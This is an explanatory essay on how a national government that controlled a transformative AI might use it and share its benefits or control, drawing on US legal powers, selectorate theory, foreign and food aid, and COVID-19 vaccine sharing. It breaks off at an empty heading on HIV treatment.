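# How national governments would use and share control of a transformative AI

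## What it means for a government to hold and share a transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power between states at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) borrow a definition from an economics paper, under which such systems can produce "a societal transition at the scale of the next industrial revolution". They have in mind soaring output, collapsing wages and machines that speed up scientific discovery. The definition used here also includes the balance of power because the countries that industrialized first went on to rule much of the world.

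If a national government controlled a transformative AI, what would it do with it, and who else would get some of the benefits or control? Answering this requires a view of how governments behave when they have something that others badly want, but not a forecast of whether or when transformative AI will arrive. Past technologies offer evidence, as does the way governments now treat frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier model is a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it.

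As of December 2026, private companies still own the frontier models, but governments increasingly decide who may use them. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How a government controls an AI that a company built

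A government holds a transformative AI when it effectively controls the system, whether or not it owns it. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides control into custody of a system, authority over its release, control of access and the final say over its use. It places the seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum.

Ownership is the most visible form of control, but it can be a weak one. Donald Trump said in June 2026 that the US government may take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). A minority stake would bring in dividends and perhaps a vote at shareholders' meetings, but it would not by itself let an official copy the weights or turn away a customer. Conversely, the research group Convergence Analysis argues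 in the discussion under its essay *Soft Nationalization* that Washington could control the uses that matter for national security, such as cyber operations and weapons development, while owning little or nothing.

A government can also buy control by contract, but only as much as the seller agrees to. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In February he threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defense.

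Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the statute's reach depends on what the government demands. The government's power to get the same product as other customers, but sooner, is well established. Its power to make a company accept new work, or to allocate the company's services on the president's conditions, rests on broad wording that governments have seldom tested. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have an even weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and by default companies may refuse orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein adds that a credible threat can change a company's behavior before any court rules, but the threat against Anthropic did not change its terms. Within days, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to designating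 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with six months for the military to stop using its services.

Under licensing, a company needs permission before it releases a model or gives a user access. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, does not require this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies may volunteer to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. But the report also says the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to one frontier model. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) was describing a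 "de facto" licensing system whose rules the administration had not published. Outsiders could not be sure whether those rules barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they did, the US government would also be using domestic licensing to decide which models other countries could have.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could, without asking Congress, stop a company from moving abroad. Under US export controls, a company that ships its own controlled chips to another country is already exporting them, and the president can change what those controls cover. Emergency economic powers would let the president block transactions with foreign parties, including transfers of money and model weights, and offenders could go to prison. These powers keep an AI within the government's reach and let officials choose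 among foreign customers, but they give officials no say in what the company trains next.

Seizing the AI would settle who holds it, but it is legally the hardest option. According to Redwood Research, a president cannot take private property without the consent of Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. *Soft Nationalization* adds the practical obstacles that several leading laboratories are deeply embedded in companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, and that a takeover would wreck those companies' plans and start a legal and political fight. One commenter on the essay objected that such reasons treat AI as a normal technology. In his view, a government frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would sort out the legal and economic difficulties.

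The commenter is probably right on the conditional question. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a leap in capability that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A transformative AI would very likely cross the threshold and make the military depend on it, so the legal limits of 2026 are weak evidence of what would bind a government in that position.

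China's government steers the country's AI laboratories without owning them by registering models, allocating computing power, buying services, setting standards and pairing private firms with state-owned ones. The Cairo Review gives a reason for the government not to take them over outright, since that could drive away the researchers and slow the work that make the laboratories valuable.

Holding an AI is a matter of degree, and a government's control can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, it may be able to forbid foreigners to use a model but unable to make the company alter it. This limits what the government can share. A government that controls only access can let an ally use the model, but it cannot hand over weights that it cannot obtain or grant a veto over training that it does not direct.

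### What a holder can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, is the fullest survey of the options. It uses "benefit sharing" for any effort to widen or speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI, and it finds three motives behind the calls for it. Some advocates want economic growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. The third motive is geopolitical, and it is the only one that a government that holds the AI could have for purely selfish reasons.

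A government might share to win support for its export controls, to open markets for its companies, or to get other states to accept safety standards. If it were very far ahead, it might share with rivals on restricted terms to reassure them that it would not threaten their basic interests. Sharing could also make a race to build advanced AI less intense, because the losers would still get part of the gains. But Dennis and colleagues point out that in some models of such races, sharing the technology itself has the opposite effect, because it narrows the gap and gives those who are behind a better chance of winning, and so more reason to compete.

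The report describes three approaches to sharing AI. The first is to share the resources used to develop it: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. States could pool computers, much as they pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or pay for cloud computing in poorer countries. This approach does the most for self-determination, because recipients can build their own systems. It also carries the most obvious danger for the holder, which may equip a competitor or someone with worse intentions. The resources depend on one another, so a country with chips but no engineers gains little.

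Another approach is to share access to finished systems. People can use a model through an application, through a programming interface that passes requests to the owner's computers, or by downloading the weights if the owner has published them. Subsidies and lower prices would widen access. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Wider access brings more misuse, and no one can withdraw weights once they are published. Access through the owner's computers leaves a country that relies on a foreign model for its public services open to threats.

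The last approach is to share profits. Companies could pledge whatever they earn above a very high threshold, governments could tax AI companies and raise their aid budgets, or an international fund could own shares and pass on the dividends. Money is the most flexible benefit because recipients can spend it on anything, but it is hard to get. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, exceeded that.

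Sharing need not be generous. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Wiaterek and Snoeij are more skeptical. They think that "sharing" may amount to dependence, and that on its present course it will reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China.

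### Benefits and power

Their complaint is easier to assess if we distinguish two kinds of gift. Benefit sharing, used here more narrowly than by Dennis and colleagues, means giving others money, goods or use of the AI while keeping all decisions about it. Power sharing means giving others a vote, a veto, the weights or a comparable capability that the holder cannot easily take back. A shipment of chips large enough to train a rival model is power sharing, although the report lists it as one more resource. A large payment can also shift the balance of power if it is permanent and big enough to found an AI industry.

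The distinction matters most when the holder wants a major concession in return. A state that closes its own advanced AI program gives up a safeguard against the holder, and aid or subscriptions that could stop next year are a poor replacement. For example, the holder might give a smaller country one of four things and change its mind after five years.

If the gift was a yearly cash transfer, the country keeps the money it has received and whatever it built with it, but no court can force a great power to make the next payment. The country suffers less if it spent the earlier payments on power stations, which keep running, than if it spent them on pensions, which need funding again the following year. Shares in the AI company would be somewhat safer than a promise of cash, because the government that holds the AI would have to confiscate property to stop the dividends. But the company, and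 the courts that would hear the complaint, would still be on that government's territory.

Metered use of a model is the clearest example of revocable access, meaning use of a technology that its owner can cut off at will. A country's hospitals, tax office and firms send their requests to data centers abroad and pay for what they use. The holder of the model can end this access within hours, or take milder steps such as slowing the service or refusing certain kinds of request. If access ends, the country keeps the software and designs the model has already produced for it but loses the means of making more, and it may already have let go the people who used to do the work. Its one good option is to switch to another supplier, so its position depends heavily on whether one exists.

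A country with a copy of the weights and its own data centers can keep running the model after a quarrel with the government that shared it. It can also modify the model, remove its safeguards or pass it on to a third state. But running the model requires chips, and Dennis and colleagues note that single companies dominate parts of the supply chain, including ASML in lithography machines and Nvidia in advanced chip design. If the sharing government has influence over those companies, it can keep the country from replacing or adding to its computers. The copy also becomes outdated as the sharing government continues training. If that government's AI speeds up research on the next one, weights that were very valuable five years earlier may be of little use.

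A veto over training looks like the largest of the four concessions, but it shares power only to the extent that the holder cannot easily override it. Because training takes place in the holder's data centers, the country must be able to detect a forbidden run and then stop it. On-site inspectors would help with detection. To stop the run, the country needs control over something the run requires, such as a share of the chips, and some proposals for joint projects between states aim to provide that control. Without it, the veto is a promise like the cash transfer, and the country might have done better to ask for the weights.

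### Three forces on the holder

Which of these a government would offer, and to whom, depends on the pressures it is under. Its leaders have to satisfy the people who keep them in power. Its interests also conflict with those of other states, and whatever it gives away may strengthen a future opponent. A government that leads an alliance also needs things from its partners, such as bases, factories or diplomatic support, and must offer something in return.

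Taken alone, these forces lead to different predictions. If domestic politics determines who benefits, the gains go first to the leader's supporters, who may be most of an electorate or a small circle, and foreigners get what those supporters are willing to spare. If rivalry between states matters most, access depends on which countries could become dangerous. A poor and distant country might get cheap access, while a technically strong one would get nothing it could build on, even if it were friendly. An alliance leader would favor the strong country, which has the most to offer in return, and would do little for the poor one unless a rival power were courting it.

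The predictions therefore differ most on close allies with capable AI industries of their own. They also diverge over time. An alliance leader has a reason to share for as long as it needs its partners, and that reason weakens if the AI can do what the partners used to do. Leaders who depend on voters have a reason to share at home for as long as votes decide who governs. The predictions differ less on the form of sharing, because access that a government can withdraw can still reward supporters, contain rivals and hold an alliance together. None of the three forces readily explains why a government would hand over the weights of its best model or give others an effective veto.

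## Whom a government must satisfy to stay in power

Leaders who decide how to use a transformative AI can lose their jobs, and the people who could remove them will want something from the AI. Selectorate theory is meant to predict how a government uses its resources from the number of people who could remove its leaders. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2005; first published 2003) sets out the theory formally and illustrates it with cases from ancient Sparta to Vichy France. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office and that they spend accordingly.

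The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing a country's leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope, according to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001). In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so the selectorate was large, but Hussein depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was the 43% of voters who chose him or, by a stricter count, just over 38%, the share he needed to beat George Bush.

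Leaders can reward supporters with public goods or private goods. Public goods, such as national defense, the rule of law and disease control, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as monopolies, rigged contracts and immunity from prosecution, benefit only the people who receive them. The theory's main prediction is that leaders with large coalitions rely on public goods, while leaders with small coalitions rely on private ones.

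### A worked example

Suppose a leader has 500 units of money and can either spend it all on a public good worth 20 units to each person in the country or divide it among the members of the winning coalition. If the coalition has 10 members, a private payment gives each of them 50 units and the public good would give them 20, so the leader makes the payments. If it has 1,000 members, each payment is only half a unit, and the public good is worth 40 times as much to each member. The two options are equal at 25 members, because 500 divided by 25 is 20, so the leader should switch to the public good when the coalition is larger than that.

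Neither leader needs to care about the rest of the population. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth 20 million units in total, but the leader with 10 supporters hands out 500 units instead. The leader with 1,000 supporters provides the public good to everyone only because it can't be limited to supporters.

The larger the selectorate, the more easily a leader can replace a disloyal supporter. A challenger might also pay 10 supporters 50 each, but pick them at random from the selectorate. With a selectorate of 20, someone who helps the challenger has an even chance of being picked, so the expected payment is 25. With a selectorate of 10,000, the chance is one in a thousand and the expected payment is 0.05. Supporters have much more to lose by defecting when the selectorate is larger, so the leader can pay them far less than 50 and keep the difference.

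In a democracy, the coalition a leader needs is about half the selectorate and private payments are small, so a voter who changes sides risks little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders have to compete by offering better policies, and that they lose office more often than autocrats do. A leader who could redesign the country's institutions would therefore choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, which in practice means universal suffrage with rigged elections. People outside the coalition would want it to be too large for anyone to buy.

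The example makes the two types of country look more distinct than they are. India holds competitive elections, but in many constituencies a local patron can deliver a whole bloc of votes, so a prime minister may need to satisfy a few patrons rather than the voters themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see the same pattern in Mayor Daley's Chicago and in Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI.

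### Whether coalition size is the real cause

Something other than coalition size might explain why countries with large coalitions have better public services. Most of these countries are democracies, which also tend to have independent courts, a free press and civil liberties. The researchers who proposed the theory tried to separate these influences statistically and reported that coalition size had a larger effect than democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) identified a mistake in that analysis.

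The book's regressions replaced each country's democracy score with only the part that coalition size could not predict. They therefore attributed any effect that could have come from either one to coalition size, just as if they had left democracy out. When Clarke and Stone put the real scores back, 33 of 70 results failed: 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, a figure that Clarke and Stone call more than four times too large. In one of the main tests, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending.

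Clarke and Stone's other complaint was about the data, which measured coalition size on a scale with five possible values and the selectorate on one with three. In the 2001 article, India, Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, the Soviet Union in 1990 and the United States before Ulysses S. Grant became president all have a coalition score of 0.75, which suggests how much such a coarse scale can miss. When Clarke and Stone tried an alternative measure of the ratio between coalition and selectorate, two results supported the theory, ten contradicted it and 17 were inconclusive. They accept that the theory could still be correct and the data at fault.

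*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), the theorists' reply in the same issue of the journal, accepted the criticism of their method and reported new tests without that method. Coalition size now had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) later replaced the crude measure with one built from the data of V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on many features of democracy. The new indicator generally predicted 30 measures of government policy better than eight standard indicators of regime type did, even among only democracies or only autocracies.

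That last result is the most useful because every country in the sample is an autocracy, so coalition size cannot simply be a proxy for democracy. But the people who invented the theory did both rounds of retesting. It is safer to conclude that governments answerable to many people provide more public goods than that coalition size is the reason.

The difference could matter if a transformative AI let a leader manage with fewer supporters while elections, courts and newspapers carried on as before. If the public's share depends on coalition size, it would start to shrink as soon as the leader needed fewer people. Those institutions might protect it for some time if it depends largely on them. The makeup of a coalition may matter too. A V-Dem policy brief reviews research arguing that a regime's survival depends on the diversity of its supporters as well as their number. A coalition drawn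 mostly from the technology industry would presumably want different things from an AI than one of the same size that included farmers, nurses and soldiers.

### Uses of a transformative AI at home

In the worked example, a leader switches to the public good when the number of supporters reaches the good's cost divided by its value to each person. A transformative AI could greatly lower that cost. If it can provide medical advice to the whole country for 50 units instead of 500, the threshold falls from 25 supporters to 2.5, and even the leader with 10 supporters will provide it. Almost any government that holds such an AI is therefore likely to offer tutoring, diagnosis and legal help, because these services please supporters at little expense.

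A larger budget does less than a lower price to make a leader buy public goods. A leader with 10 supporters and 50,000 units still does more for them by handing out another 500, or 50 each, than by spending it on the original public good, which is worth 20 to each of them. Supporters who are already very rich may care less about extra money, so a leader with an enormous windfall would eventually spend some of it on public goods. But the public might wait a long time, while the gap between the supporters and everyone else grew.

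Some public goods cost little but can still endanger a ruler. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith study leaders who fear a revolution. These leaders can appease the public with more public goods or suppress the ones that help people organize, such as freedom of assembly and of information. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue, and leaders who do not rely on their people's work and taxes are freer to choose suppression. A small-coalition government might therefore give every household an excellent AI doctor but only a censored AI assistant.

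A dividend from AI profits works as a public good if the law entitles every citizen to the same amount, because nobody has to be loyal to collect it. If officials decide who qualifies, it becomes a private good and a way to control people. Even democratic leaders have a reason to favor their supporters, since money paid to opponents wins few votes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues interpret part of Clinton's tax and welfare program as an attempt to move resources to the people who had elected him. If the US government took the stakes in AI companies that Trump has talked about, it could be tempted to do the same with the proceeds, perhaps by favoring certain regions or age groups.

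Governments traditionally reward their backers with contracts, and AI would give them another valuable reward to offer, exclusive access. A bank can make a fortune if its trading model is better than its competitors', but it loses that advantage if everyone gets the same model. A government that decides which companies may use the best AI can therefore reward its friends without giving them money. The Trump administration may have had only security in mind when it decided who could use new frontier models, and having this power is not evidence that officials have used it for patronage. But as long as the rules are unpublished, outsiders have little chance of telling whether a decision was made for security or patronage.

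Policing can provide a public good, such as safer streets, and a private good, such as a promise that the police will ignore a supporter's crimes. It can also include surveillance of opponents, which benefits mainly the leader. An AI that could read a whole country's messages would make both repression and medicine cheaper, and selectorate theory does not imply that a ruler would choose between them. A ruler with a small coalition could afford both. A leader who depended on half the electorate would have more reason to limit surveillance, because the police could not easily watch millions of opponents without also watching voters whose support the leader needed.

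### What foreigners would have to offer

People abroad are outside the selectorate. If the leader with 1,000 supporters sends 50 units to another country, each supporter loses the equivalent of 0.05 units and gains nothing unless the gift brings some benefit. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that a government will share with foreigners when it can get something its supporters value in return.

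*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) models aid as payment for a change in the recipient government's policy, such as a vote at the United Nations or permission to open a military base. In the model, the recipient's citizens dislike the change, so their leader has to compensate enough of them to stay in power.

The price of a concession depends on how many supporters the recipient country's leader needs to stay in power. Suppose the concession costs every citizen 5 units. A leader who needs 10 supporters can make up their losses with 50 units of aid and ignore everyone else, while a leader who needs 1,000 supporters would require 5,000 units. We would therefore expect donors to make most of their deals with poor autocracies, and to pay more when they buy a concession from a more democratic government.

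The size of the donor's own coalition matters for a similar reason. If a leader with 1,000 supporters gives 50 units of aid, each supporter loses 0.05, so the aid is well worth giving for a concession that each of them values at 1. A leader with 10 supporters would refuse the same deal because each supporter would lose 5. Since a foreign policy success benefits all of a donor's supporters at once, leaders who need many supporters gain the most from it.

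The 2007 article tested the model on US aid since the Second World War. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) extended the tests to aid from OECD members between 1960 and 2001. As predicted, the donors were rich and had large coalitions, and relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among the recipients, however, those with more wealth and larger coalitions received more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that OECD members had little humanitarian motivation. Both charitable and selfish donors might favor poor countries when choosing whom to aid, but a charitable donor would be unlikely to give more to the richer recipients.

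*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) provides independent evidence that the US uses aid to buy votes. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. US aid to a country rises by 59% when it joins the council, and the effect is larger in years of important diplomatic events. This is good evidence that the aid is buying votes, because joining gives a country a valuable vote without making it poorer.

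In the model, these deals leave both leaders better off and the recipient's citizens worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest this is why many people in poor countries hate the United States and also want to live there. AI could make the problem worse. Cash might reach the public, but a surveillance system given to a foreign ruler in exchange for mineral rights would make the ruler more secure, while the citizens would lose the minerals and find it harder to protest.

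Sharing AI also differs from ordinary aid in what the government gives up. If it had computers to spare, it would give up very little by letting a foreign school system use its model, and a small concession in return would be enough to justify it. While computers are scarce, each foreign request displaces a domestic one, and the leader has to explain to voters why the service at home is slow or expensive. So a government might share more access as AI got cheaper to run, even if it cared no more about foreigners than before.

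### Food aid and the interests behind it

American food aid is a long-running example of a government giving foreigners something its own citizens produce. In 1954, President Eisenhower created the program now called Food for Peace, when rising productivity had left American farmers with surplus crops and falling incomes. The program's supporters say it has fed more than four billion people.

Shipping companies gained from food aid too. US law requires that a minimum share of it travel on US-flagged ships. According to testimony by the GAO, the agency that audits government programs for Congress, the share was 50% in 1954, rose to 75% in 1985 and returned to 50% in 2012. Defenders of the rule say it keeps ships and crews available for the military. In *International Food Assistance*, the GAO calculated that the rule raised the cost of shipping food aid by 23%, or $107 million, between April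 2011 and the end of the 2014 fiscal year.

That was about a third of a dollar per American, too little for most voters to notice, but the total was a lot of money for a handful of shipping companies. The companies win because they care enough to lobby, while the taxpayers who cover the cost do not. The simple version of selectorate theory, in which every supporter counts equally, does not explain this.

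In February 2025 the Trump administration announced the closure of USAID, the agency that ran most American foreign aid, including Food for Peace. Within days, lawmakers from farm states announced a bill to move Food for Peace to the Department of Agriculture, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Revamped Food for Peace Bypasses the Countries Closest to Famine*. The program moved in December. Trump had tried to end the program, and farm-state legislators restarted it, Morris reported in *Trump targeted an international food aid program* (2026).

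The department's first agreement, in February 2026, provided up to $452 million of food to seven countries through the UN's World Food Programme. All of the food had to come from the United States, which ruled out buying it closer to the people who needed it or giving them cash to spend at local markets. The Fence Post's *USDA to buy $452 million in commodities for food aid* quotes Luke Lindberg, the official in charge, as saying that under the department the program "will benefit American farmers and producers" as well as people in need. On the day the department published the details, farm groups urged Congress to keep the program there (Clayton 2026, *Ag Groups Press Case on Food for Peace*).

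Need did not determine the list of recipients. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, five of the seven countries needed life-saving help, but El Salvador and Rwanda did not meet the threshold for an emergency. The agreement provided nothing to Sudan, which was in its third consecutive year of famine, or to Afghanistan and Yemen, where millions of people were one step from famine. The department has not explained its choices. They may reflect diplomatic bargaining. Blankenship (2026) reported in *As U.S. government looks to leverage food aid* that Washington was now using food for starving children as a diplomatic tool while nutrition bars piled up in American factories.

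In August the coalition behind the program, including shipping companies, farmers, millers and dockworkers, gathered at the Port of New Orleans around a ship bound for Kenya. MarineLink's *Food for Peace Program Begins Wheat Shipment to Kenya* (2026) reports that the American-flagged ship had loaded 28,420 tons of Louisiana rice, which together with wheat from Houston could feed more than a million people for a year.

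The episode suggests that a program for foreigners is much more likely to survive when powerful people at home earn a living from it. It is not a clean test, because other humanitarian programs also survived, by moving to the State Department, and because American farmers' support did not preserve food aid to every hungry country. USAID's closure is also hard to reconcile with the idea that aid buys concessions. If the concessions were worth buying for 60 years, it is unclear why a president would close the agency that handled so many of the purchases. A defender of the model could say that Trump's supporters valued the concessions less than earlier coalitions had, but without separate evidence of what they valued, that explanation would fit any decision.

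A government that shared a transformative AI under similar pressures would probably prefer gifts that its own companies supply. Giving foreigners credits with an American cloud provider is like shipping them Louisiana rice, because the government pays a domestic company to supply the aid. Recipients could spend cash with a competitor instead, and a copy of the weights would let them stop buying altogether. Companies that sell AI could also push their government to share more widely than voters would ask it to, just as farmers kept food aid going when the president wanted to end it. But these companies want customers, and countries too poor to become customers could end up in Sudan's position unless someone else paid.

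### Moral concern

People sometimes help strangers because they think it is right, which is an objection to this argument. Voters may support aid without expecting anything back, and leaders have their own convictions. Selectorate theory can account for compassionate voters, because a leader who depends on them can win support by doing what they approve of.

A large coalition of supporters can make a government more generous even if its citizens are no kinder than anyone else's. Suppose that relieving a famine abroad costs 500 units of money and that each supporter would value the relief at one unit. A leader with 1,000 supporters would fund it, because it takes only half a unit per supporter. A leader with 10 equally compassionate supporters would have to spend 50 units per supporter and would not. The leader with 1,000 supporters would also keep the money at home if each of them valued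 the relief at only a quarter of a unit.

Whether a government that controls a transformative AI would use it to help other countries depends on the cost. If it could provide medical advice to a poor country for a hundredth of what it costs to send doctors, weak sympathy among voters might be enough for it to do so. It would be less likely to give away the AI's weights out of sympathy, because its supporters would weigh that sympathy against their fear of creating a rival.

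Leaders' own beliefs are harder to fit into a theory that assumes they want only to stay in office. Greene and Licht (2023) argue in *Donor Political Preferences and the Allocation of Aid* that leaders of Western democracies also use aid to carry out their parties' long-term programs. In a coalition government, a leader may give control of aid policy to a partner with different priorities. If governments shared AI in the same way, an election could change who received it even if the number of voters the government had to satisfy stayed the same.

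Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that richer recipients got more aid, which weakens compassion as a general explanation for aid. But the finding describes averages over four decades, so there may be exceptions. The best-known candidate is the American program that paid for HIV drugs in Africa. Medicines are also more like AI than grain is, because a company usually owns the formula and may lose money if its government gives the product away.

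## How governments shared vaccines and HIV drugs

Governments shared COVID-19 vaccines and HIV drugs very differently, even though companies own the patents on both, both are cheap when made in bulk, and people die for lack of them. In 2021, rich countries vaccinated most of their adults before most people in the poorest countries could get a first dose. The United States, however, paid for the HIV treatment of millions of Africans for two decades. The most likely reason for the difference is scarcity. In early 2021, every vaccine dose sent abroad meant that someone at home had to wait, whereas Americans did not go without HIV drugs because Ugandans received them.

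### The queue for vaccines

Governments ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech if regulators authorized the vaccine, and other rich countries signed similar contracts. By late March 2021, confirmed purchases had reached 8.6 billion doses, more than one for every person alive (Taylor, 2021, *Will India’s export controls doom supply for low- and middle-income countries*).

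Factories needed many months to fill those orders, so a country's place in the queue mattered more than the size of its order. The US government gave its own orders priority under the Defense Production Act, the law it later threatened to use against Anthropic. That winter, Canada imported its Pfizer vaccine from Belgium, although Pfizer had a factory in neighboring Michigan.

The European Union allowed vaccine exports mainly on the condition that companies had delivered what they owed its members. From late January 2021, companies needed permission to ship vaccines out of the bloc, and governments could refuse it to any company that had not met this condition. AstraZeneca was on track to deliver only 40% of its agreed supply for the first quarter, according to the BBC's *Covid*. Speciale, Dendrinou and Follain (2021) reported in March that Italy had used the rule to block 250,000 AstraZeneca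 doses bound for Australia. One of Italy's reasons was that it did not consider Australia a vulnerable country, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

By late March the European Commission had approved hundreds of export requests and refused only that one, so the EU was sending large quantities of vaccine abroad while its own citizens waited. This is the best counterexample to the claim that governments serve their citizens first. European leaders drew heavy criticism at home for these exports, and Fortune (2021) reported that the EU tightened its controls at the end of the month.

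Poorer countries relied on COVAX, a pool that bought vaccines in bulk to distribute them fairly. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, ran it with the World Health Organization (WHO) and other partners. They hoped to cover 20% of people in the poorer member countries by the end of 2021. The main supplier was to be the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, which produced AstraZeneca's vaccine under license.

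India led the way on vaccine donations while its case numbers were flat and wealthier governments dithered, Taylor notes. But when infections surged in March, the government halted exports. By then India had sent 60.5 million doses abroad, including 17.7 million to COVAX, according to Endpoints News' *Covid-19 roundup*. Exports to COVAX resumed only in November, when infections had fallen to their lowest level in months. AP (2021) reported that the Serum Institute had delivered just under 30 million of the 200 million doses it was contracted to supply to COVAX.

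The Indian government could decide where the doses went because the factory was on its territory, even though it had not invented the vaccine and did not own the company that made it. COVAX's contracts did not prevent this. A country that buys access to an AI running in data centers in another country would be in a position similar to COVAX's.

### When the United States began to give

The United States offered more vaccine to other countries as demand at home fell. In March 2021 it lent Mexico and Canada 4 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which US regulators had not authorized. Vaccination in the United States peaked in mid-April at more than 3 million doses a day. Later that month the Biden administration promised to share up to 60 million more AstraZeneca doses. In May, as vaccination appointments went unfilled, it added 20 million doses of the vaccines that Americans were using,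 and in June it said it would buy 500 million Pfizer doses for poorer countries.

The United States became the largest donor of COVID-19 vaccines, sending many of them through COVAX, and President Biden said it would not use them to secure favors. But the donations began with doses that Americans could not use, and they grew as fewer Americans wanted a dose.

In April 2021 the head of the WHO said that almost one in four people in high-income countries had received a vaccine, compared with one in more than 500 in low-income countries. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for 185 countries and territories, excluding China, on December 8, 2021, a year after the first public vaccinations. The doses per person in this table are the paper's estimate of deaths averted per person divided by its estimate of deaths averted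 per dose.

| Countries by income | First and second doses per person | Fully vaccinated | Deaths averted per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.43 | 68.8% | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 1.10 | 50.1% | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 0.75 | 29.8% | 22 |
| Low | 0.10 | 3.6% | 2.7 |

To estimate how many deaths vaccines prevented, Watson and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's excess deaths (those above the normal number), then ran the model again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year. It would have prevented another 156,900 if every country in COVAX's program for poorer members had reached the 20% target, or another 599,300 if every country had reached the WHO's 40% target. In low-income countries, vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths, and reaching the 40% target would have raised that to about 380,000.

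These figures show the value of extra doses, since the model did not take any from rich countries to meet the targets. Redistributing existing doses might have saved fewer lives overall. An average dose prevented more deaths in high-income countries than in low-income ones, partly because rich countries had more effective vaccines. But rich countries gave their early doses to the old and sick, and later ones to young adults who were unlikely to die. Moving some of those later doses to elderly people in poor countries would probably have saved lives on balance, if health services there could have delivered them. Watson and colleagues' reasons for low coverage include reluctance to be vaccinated, hoarding by richer countries, and companies breaking their contracts with COVAX.

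### Chinese and Russian vaccines

China had very few infections in early 2021 because of its strict border controls and lockdowns, so it could export vaccines at little risk to its own people. It sold most of them, and large buyers included Indonesia, Brazil, Turkey and Chile, middle-income countries that could pay but were far back in the queue for Western vaccines. It donated a small share to many countries in Asia and Africa, often in batches of a few hundred thousand doses.

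Some evidence suggests that politics affected which countries were offered Chinese vaccines. Paraguay said in March 2021 that intermediaries had offered it Chinese doses if it broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan. It could not confirm that the intermediaries represented the Chinese government, and China denied the story. Commercial motives explain the broader pattern of sales at least as well as diplomatic ones.

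Russia began selling its Sputnik V vaccine abroad while many Russians were refusing to take it, which freed doses for export. But it struggled to produce enough, and Argentina, an early customer, waited months for second doses. The Chinese and Russian governments, like the American one, found it easier to part with vaccines when their own citizens did not urgently want them, but they reached that point earlier.

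### Two decades of HIV treatment

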